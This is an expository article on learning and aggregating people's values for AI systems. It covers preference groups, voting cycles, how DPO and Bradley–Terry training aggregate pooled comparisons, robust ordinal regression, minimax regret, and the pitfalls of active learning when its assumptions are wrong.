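In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions, so that it learns how to act for each group as well as how the group ranks things. It starts from a fixed set of comparisons, as with the trains. A simulated agent then practises acting on each group's weights, and people regularly compare samples of its behaviour, both overall and on each value. The researchers added these later comparisons because a reward that ranks old examples correctly can still produce bad behaviour when an agent is trained to maximise it.

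The researchers tested the method with simulated people in two settings. In the first, 15 firefighters had five value systems built from professionalism and proximity. In the second, 28 people had 14 value systems for a car that must reach its destination, avoid endangering pedestrians and give its passengers a smooth ride. The researchers compared the method with the train method, which involves no further questions, and with PbMORL, a 2024 method that learns behaviour for any set of weights. PbMORL doesn't form groups, so the researchers sorted people into groups afterwards. The largest loss is the most that someone could lose by getting the behaviour learned for one of the groups instead of the best behaviour for their own weights.

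| | Train method | PbMORL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: choices matched | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: coherence | 85.9% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Firefighters: conciseness | 16.3% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Firefighters: largest loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: choices matched | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: coherence | 69.5% | 76.1% | 83.9% |
| Car: conciseness | 5.1% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
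| Car: largest loss | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The extra questions clearly matter, since the train method's behaviour was useless in both settings. The new method has a solid lead over PbMORL with the firefighters and in learning what the car's values mean, but its lead in the car's behaviour is smaller than the variation between runs. The new method usually found four of the five firefighter value systems, and between four and six groups for the fourteen car systems. In some runs one group was redundant, because it behaved identically to another despite having different weights.

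By the settings the researchers list, each simulated firefighter compared about 88,000 pairs of action sequences, separately for each value and overall. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer. As in their earlier simulations, they built the simulated people to rank everything by weighted sums on one grounding, so the results can't show that human societies contain such groups.

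### When everyone gets the same decision

An assistant that suggests train routes can treat the groups separately, and there is a good case for doing so. Any two of the three Swiss rankings disagree on at least 43% of the pairs, so using the comfort ranking for the cost group would often lead to recommending the wrong train. A vote wouldn't help the cost group, because the comfort group contains two thirds of the travellers and would win whenever its members voted together.

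But a railway runs one timetable, a hospital needs one rule for allocating kidneys, and a developer may have to release one model to users it knows nothing about. In these cases, someone still has to combine the groups' rankings after finding the groups, and the obvious method, majority vote, may not produce a ranking.

Suppose a hundred people must agree on a route for a shared bus:

- 40 rank the highway first, then the city road, then the coast road.
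- 35 rank the city road first, then the coast road, then the highway.
- 25 rank the coast road first, then the highway, then the city road.

The highway beats the city road by 65 votes to 35, the city road beats the coast road by 75 to 25, and the coast road beats the highway by 60 to 40. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever route the bus takes, at least 60 of the 100 people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

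*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats training on pooled comparisons as a tournament between possible answers, and points to the rules that voting theorists use to pick a winner. In the bus example, these rules disagree. Condorcet's rule picks the option that beats all the others, but no route does. Copeland's rule counts victories, and each route has one, so they tie. A maximal lottery, which is another name for the Nash solution, picks the highway 50% of the time, the coast road 30% and the city road 20%. The Borda count adds up all the votes an option gets against the others, so the city road, which the lottery picks least often, wins with 110 votes, ahead of the highway with 105 and the coast road with 85.

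Developers who train on pooled answers have in effect picked one of these rules. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization follows the Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model does too when raters see every pair equally often. In the bus example, it would produce an ordinary ranking with the city road on top and no sign of the circle.

If people agree on what two values mean and differ only in how they weigh them, majority preferences can't form a cycle. If people are lined up by the weight they give to one of the values, then for any two routes, everyone on one side of some point in the line prefers one route and everyone on the other side prefers the other. The person in the middle is therefore always in the majority, so the majority's ranking is the same as that person's. With three values, three equal groups that each care about a different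 value can produce a cycle, so a shared grounding isn't enough to prevent one.

One alternative to voting is to average people's scores. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the average across types of user is the best target when everyone must share a model, but it can't be determined from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 20 raters out of 100 prefer answer A by 6 points and the other 80 prefer B by 1 point. A is better by 0.4 points on average. Under Bradley–Terry, though, B wins about 59% of the votes, because a 6-point preference produces only slightly more reliable votes than a 3-point one. If all 100 raters preferred B by 0.34 points, the votes would split the same way, but B would be better on average. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion in standard training, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

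The choice with the lowest average loss can still leave a small group very badly off. Chidambaram and colleagues measure each group's loss against a model trained for that group alone, and propose choosing the model that makes the largest group loss as small as possible. Suppose that under the most comfortable timetable the comfort group loses nothing, the time group loses 6 points and the cost group loses 8, while under a compromise each group loses 3. With the Swiss group sizes, the comfortable timetable has the lower average loss (2.1 against 3), but its largest loss is 8, against 3 for the compromise. In the simulation with polling data from four countries, the largest loss for any country was 3.18 with a single model trained on the pooled answers and 1.73 with their method.

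Both rules assume that a point means the same in every group. Bradley–Terry measures points by how consistently people choose, so a decisive group will seem to care more than a hesitant one. Majority voting and the Borda count avoid that comparison by counting each preference equally, however strongly the person feels.

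## What to do when the structure is unknown

Developers have to build assistants before anyone settles whether people's values form a complete ranking, a weighted sum, or something with gaps or cycles. They can treat the structure as another unknown by asking some questions solely to test their assumptions and comparing how well several structures fit the answers. They can then keep every value system consistent with the answers and choose the next question to distinguish between them.

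### Questions that can expose a wrong assumption

A questionnaire that asks about each pair once and accepts only a choice can hardly contradict anyone's theory. Four additions make it more revealing.

| Question | Telling result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair twice in a session, and again days later | Answers differ as often within a session as between sessions | A change of mind |
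| All three pairs among A, B and C, several times each | The same cycle every time | Any ranking, and any mixture of rankings |
| A pair the person couldn't decide on, with one option slightly improved | The person still can't decide | A tie between the original options |
| Any pair, with "can't decide" as an answer | The person often declines to choose | A complete ranking that the person can report |

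Each result has other possible explanations. For example, the difference between two options may be too small for the person to notice. To rule this out, the interviewer should improve each option in turn, as with the two careers.

To test whether a weighted sum fits, one can also ask whether a preference flips when another feature changes, as with the wine and the soup, and whether a driver refuses a slower route no matter how much fuel it saves.

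Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, combined some of these ideas. He showed 138 people 50 menus of two, three or four options, where each option was one of the same six pairs of gift cards. The menus included every two-option combination, so cycles could appear, and people could tick several options, so ties could appear too. For each person, he counted the fewest choices he had to discard for a complete ranking to fit the rest. The average was about 11 of the 50, whereas the count for simulated random choosers was never below 25. The count was 15 or less for 100 people, and 83% of them had at least one tie in their ranking, which a forced choice would have recorded as a preference.

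People might also tick both boxes because they can't rank the two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say this directly when comparing gambles, and around 40% did so at least once, though not often. Forcing people to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals, so letting them decline may also improve their remaining answers.

Deliberate coin flips between options are harder to interpret because, according to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), people may randomise when they are indifferent, want to hedge, or can't rank the options. The paper tests whether choices could come from broad classes of complete preferences, meaning preferences that rank every pair of options. It counts only choices that couldn't as evidence that someone can't rank the options.

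### Comparing structures on new answers

An analyst can fit each candidate structure to some of a person's answers and test it on the rest. Testing on the same answers would favor looser structures, because a looser structure always fits at least as well as a stricter version of itself. In an experiment by Bouacida, complete rankings accounted for 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for gaps in the rankings or differences too small to notice didn't help. Letting choices depend on which other options were on the menu raised the figure to 96%. The increase may mean that menus matter a great deal, or that a theory this permissive would fit almost anything. Testing the theory's predictions on new menus would help to show which.

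The highest achievable score is usually below 100%. If someone departs from their usual answer 12% of the time on a set of hard pairs, as people in the kidney studies did, no structure can be expected to predict more than 88% of those answers. Detecting small differences between structures also takes many answers. With 100 held-out answers and about 90% predicted correctly, the margin of error is six percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the right and wrong structures in the cancer simulation.

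The best structure may also differ from person to person. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. People knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were split between the other two. For each structure, the paper scored how well each person's choices fit it, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit the structure if we assume the person wasted up to 10% of their budget through inconsistency.

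| Structure | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Treats the states as equally likely and averages utilities | 28.6% |
| Gives special weight to the worse of the two payoffs with unknown chances | 39.6% |
| Treats the states as equally likely but needn't average utilities | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| A broad class that includes all of the above | 68.2% |

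The broad class had to do best, since it contains the others. The comparison between special weights and equal likelihood is more informative, because neither structure is a special case of the other. Special weights fitted 42.9% of people better and equal likelihood fitted 44.8% better, so using either one for everybody would have given more than 40% of the sample the worse-fitting structure. (These scores measure fit to choices already made, not predictions of new ones.)

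Results also vary between experiments, so a developer can't safely take the structure from someone else's study. Allowing for gaps in preferences explained nothing extra in Bouacida's data, but *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of its participants behaved as one theory of incomplete preferences predicts, and that mistakes didn't account for the pattern.

Two models that predict equally well can still attribute different values to the same person. The simulated Shanghai drivers and their learned copies took the same routes despite having different weights. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, report a similar problem with B-REX, an older method that learned simulated users' priorities from comparisons of routes. With enough comparisons, B-REX predicted nearly as accurately as their own method, but its weights still pointed in a noticeably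 different direction from the true ones. An analyst with two equally accurate models should find a pair of options that the models rank differently and ask the person about it.

### Keeping every value system that fits

Many methods report one best-fitting set of weights even when thousands of others fit the answers equally well. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, object that choosing one of them is arbitrary. Their approach, which later researchers call robust ordinal regression, keeps them all. It gives each option a score

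U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)

where each uᵢ can have any shape, as long as it never falls when an option improves on value i. A function U is compatible if it reproduces every comparison the person has reported. The method then defines two relations:

- a is necessarily at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every compatible function.
- a is possibly at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one compatible function.

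To find the necessary and possible preferences, a computer calculates the smallest and largest values that U(a) − U(b) can take. If the smallest is zero or more, the preference for a over b is necessary. If only the largest is zero or more, the preference is possible but not necessary. Before the person has answered anything, the only necessary preferences are those where one option is at least as good as the other on every value. Each informative answer adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, so the two relations converge.

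For example, a person might judge options by a weighted sum of two values, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The option (8, 2), which scores 8 on the first value and 2 on the second, is then worth 8w + 2(1 − w). Suppose the person chooses (8, 2) over (5, 6), and (4, 9) over (9, 1).

| Comparison | When the first option is better | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) over (5, 6) | w > 0.571 | Reported |
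| (4, 9) over (9, 1) | w < 0.615 | Reported |
| (6, 5) over (7, 3) | w < 0.667 | Necessary |
| (10, 0) over (7, 4.4) | w > 0.595 | Open |

Only weights between 0.571 and 0.615 are consistent with the two reports. With any of these weights, (6, 5) ranks above (7, 3), although nobody asked about that pair. The ranking of (10, 0) and (7, 4.4) depends on which weight is used, so that pair is worth asking about because the answer would cut the remaining range roughly in half.

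If the person can't decide, their values may be incomplete, as well as the analyst's knowledge of them. To test this, the analyst could improve the first option to (10.5, 0), which ranks above (7, 4.4) under every remaining weight. A person with a single weight should then choose the improved option, unless the difference is too small for them to notice. Someone who still can't decide may not have a single weight.

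### When no value system fits

Now suppose the person reports that (7, 3) beats (6, 5). That requires w to be above 0.667, but an earlier answer requires it to be below 0.615, so no value of w satisfies both. Greco and colleagues list three possible causes. The person may have made an error, their preferences may not have the assumed form, or the answers may conflict because the preferences are unstable or depend on something missing from the list of values.

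The analyst can keep every function that fits the reports closely enough. Or a program can search for the smallest sets of reports whose removal makes the rest consistent, and the person can decide which to withdraw. In the example, dropping the new report restores the old range, and dropping the choice of (4, 9) over (9, 1) leaves every weight above 0.667. The interviewer should therefore ask about those two pairs again.

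If the person stands by both answers, the simple weighted sum is probably wrong. A rule that gives 10 points for scoring at least 7 on the first value and 20 points for scoring at least 9 on the second fits all three reports. It belongs to the wider family that Greco and colleagues allow, in which the functions needn't be straight lines. The rule was already consistent with the original two reports, so (6, 5) was "necessarily" better than (7, 3) only if we assumed straight lines.

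Allowing more structures makes such mistakes less likely but yields fewer conclusions. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) points out that a simpler version of a model, if it still fits, supports every prediction the richer model does and may support more, and it counts this in favour of the simpler version. But the extra predictions are useful only if they are right, so the next questions should test some of them.

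Even when the structure is right, a recommendation may depend on which fitted function is used. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses necessary and possible preferences to check how much it does, by considering other functions close to the best-fitting one.

### Probabilities and worst cases

Robust ordinal regression in its basic form treats every answer as certain, so one mistaken answer can rule out the true weights. A Bayesian method gives each possible weight a probability, then updates that probability based on how likely the person's answers would be if that weight were correct. Suppose an analyst considers w = 0.5 and w = 0.6 equally likely and assumes Bradley–Terry noise. The chance of choosing (8, 2) over (5, 6) is 38% if w is 0.5 and 55% if it is 0.6. If the person chooses (8, 2), the probability that w is 0.6 rises from 50%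 to 59%.

Because no set of weights ever reaches zero probability, contradictory answers are no longer obvious. The analyst has to check separately whether even the most probable weights predict answers well. One can also assign probabilities to whole structures and update them in the same way, but if every structure on the list is wrong, the probabilities will usually still concentrate on one of them.

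Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define it in three steps, where U is the set of utility functions that the answers still allow:

1. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) for any u in U.
2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available alternative.
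3. The recommended option is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

If w is between 0.571 and 0.615, wrongly giving someone (10, 0) loses them at most 0.17 points, while wrongly giving them (7, 4.4) loses them at most 0.15. The rule therefore recommends (7, 4.4).

This also gives a reason to stop asking. *RIGA* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to keep asking until the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, an assistant choosing between these two options can stop, even though it doesn't know which is better. A researcher who wants to know the person's values would keep asking. Regret depends on the scale of the utility numbers, so comparing it across structures with different scales would be misleading.

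Braziunas and Boutilier use the method with utilities in which some features interact, as the wine and soup did. Since people can meaningfully compare only five or six features at a time, most of their questions each concern a small group of features, with everything else held fixed. The answers show what a person prefers within a group but not how much the groups matter relative to each other, so the interviewer also has to ask a few questions about whole options.

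### Choosing the next question

Active learning means choosing each question based on the answers so far. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer will, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

Suppose a learner considers two sets of weights equally likely. For one pair of routes, both sets predict a 50% chance of each answer. For another pair, one set predicts a 90% chance that the person picks the first route, and the other predicts 10%. The learner's overall forecast is 50–50 for both pairs, but the answer for the first pair would reveal nothing about the weights. The expected information gain is zero for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second, out of the one bit needed to distinguish the two sets with certainty.

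MAPLE used a simpler rule. For each candidate set of weights, it took the probability of the less likely answer, then averaged these probabilities and favoured questions with a high average. In the example, the useless pair scores higher, 0.5 to 0.1. MAPLE's main innovation was to have a language model turn a user's written instructions into initial weights, which it then refined with comparisons. After five comparisons about routes, versions using different language models from 2024 predicted 85% to 88% of simulated users' choices, compared with 79% for B-REX.

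Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations instead of instructions. Someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee and carefully avoids the laptop, but pays little attention to the distance from a person nearby. The robot then learns a misleading weight for that distance, and a standard active learner has to spend its first questions correcting it. Their method works as follows:

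1. Sort the features into those the person demonstrated well, those they demonstrated poorly, and those that don't matter for the task.
2. Keep the learned weights for the well-demonstrated features, treat the weights for the poorly demonstrated ones as unknown, and set the rest close to zero.
3. Ask about the two movements with the highest expected information gain, which will now differ mainly on the poorly demonstrated features.
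4. Optionally, tell the person which features the robot is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on those.

In two simulated settings with four relevant features each, the researchers tested all 20 cases in which one or two features were poorly demonstrated. On average, the reward from the learned weights was 13.0% higher than with standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage in a single case was 30.8%, after four questions.

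They then tested the new starting weights and the explanations, separately and together, in a study of 12 people. Each person answered ten questions on each of two tasks in all four conditions. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though participants didn't significantly prefer having them.

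This is good evidence that better-aimed questions save effort, but weaker evidence that the method can infer unknown values. The researchers told participants the four goals and showed them examples of movements that scored well, so the study measured how well people passed on goals they had been given. The researchers also gave the program the correct list of poorly demonstrated features. In the simulations, the program had to work out the list itself, and when it wrongly listed a well-demonstrated feature, it lost useful information until new answers replaced it. The method also assumes throughout that values take the form of a weighted sum.

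Another drawback appeared in simulations with one poorly demonstrated feature, where the explanations helped at first but results got worse as the questions continued. Like answers to local questions, answers about a single feature don't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant noticed this and wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature.

### When active learning misleads

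In the earlier example, asking for a choice between (7, 3) and (6, 5) showed that the weighted sum was wrong. An active learner that assumed a weighted sum and error-free answers would never have asked that question. Every remaining weight predicted the same answer, so the expected information gain was zero. The learner would have kept narrowing the weight's range between 0.571 and 0.615, becoming more certain of its estimate even though there was no true weight to find.

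Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that a wrong model does damage twice, because active learning uses it both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. They analyse numerical predictions in general and split the squared error into three parts:

error = (best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (learned − best)

Here "best" is the prediction of the best model the assumed structure allows, and "learned" is the prediction of the model fitted to the answers. The full result averages each part over the cases where the model will be used. Suppose the best model's prediction is 3 too high. If the learned model's prediction is 1 higher still, the squared error is 9 + 1 + 6 = 16. If it is 1 lower, the squared error is 9 + 1 − 6 = 4. The choice of questions affects whether the learned model's prediction falls above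 or below the best model's, much as the mix of questions changed the driver's fitted ranking.

Tang and colleagues therefore choose questions that are informative, resemble the cases the model will face, and tend to push the model's errors in the opposite direction to those of the best model. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing questions only for informativeness, resemblance or both. It is difficult to do because the learner has to estimate the direction of an error without knowing the truth.

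Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well active learning works when its assumptions about people's preferences are wrong. They used simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, and learners that assumed people judged options by a weighted sum of features. When the simulated people followed if–then rules instead, active learning did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and only slightly better when there were many. When they used features that the learner couldn't see, active learning's advantage over random questions shrank as the number of missing features grew.

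A change of mind during the interview could do more harm. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions to suit values the person no longer held. Ordinary noise on close pairs was less of a problem, and a Bayesian active learner still did better than random questions. The advantage almost vanished if the person's weights varied from one question to the next. In most of these cases, active learning lost its advantage but did not do much worse than random questions, so it is still a reasonable choice when the structure is roughly right.

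People may also be least reliable on the questions most useful to a learner. Whatever the true weight, (10, 0) and (7, 4.4) differ in value by at most 0.17 points, so under Bradley–Terry the person would choose the better one at most 54% of the time. If the same trade-off is available on a larger scale, such as (100, 0) against (70, 44), that maximum rises to 85%.

Mahmud and colleagues found this conflict in their route simulation. Users couldn't answer when the two routes were too similar on the values that mattered most to them. They could answer about 64% of all possible questions, but only 43% of those the uncertainty rule selected. When a language model used earlier complaints to screen out questions that seemed too hard, the share rose to 58%, still lower than for questions picked at random.

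A simple precaution is to pick some questions at random and keep their answers out of the fitting. If ten of forty questions are random, the learner can choose only thirty, but the other ten provide a test that doesn't depend on its assumptions. Ten answers can reveal only large failures. If a structure should predict 95% of answers, one miss in ten is weak evidence against it, but four or more would happen by chance in only about one in a thousand interviews.
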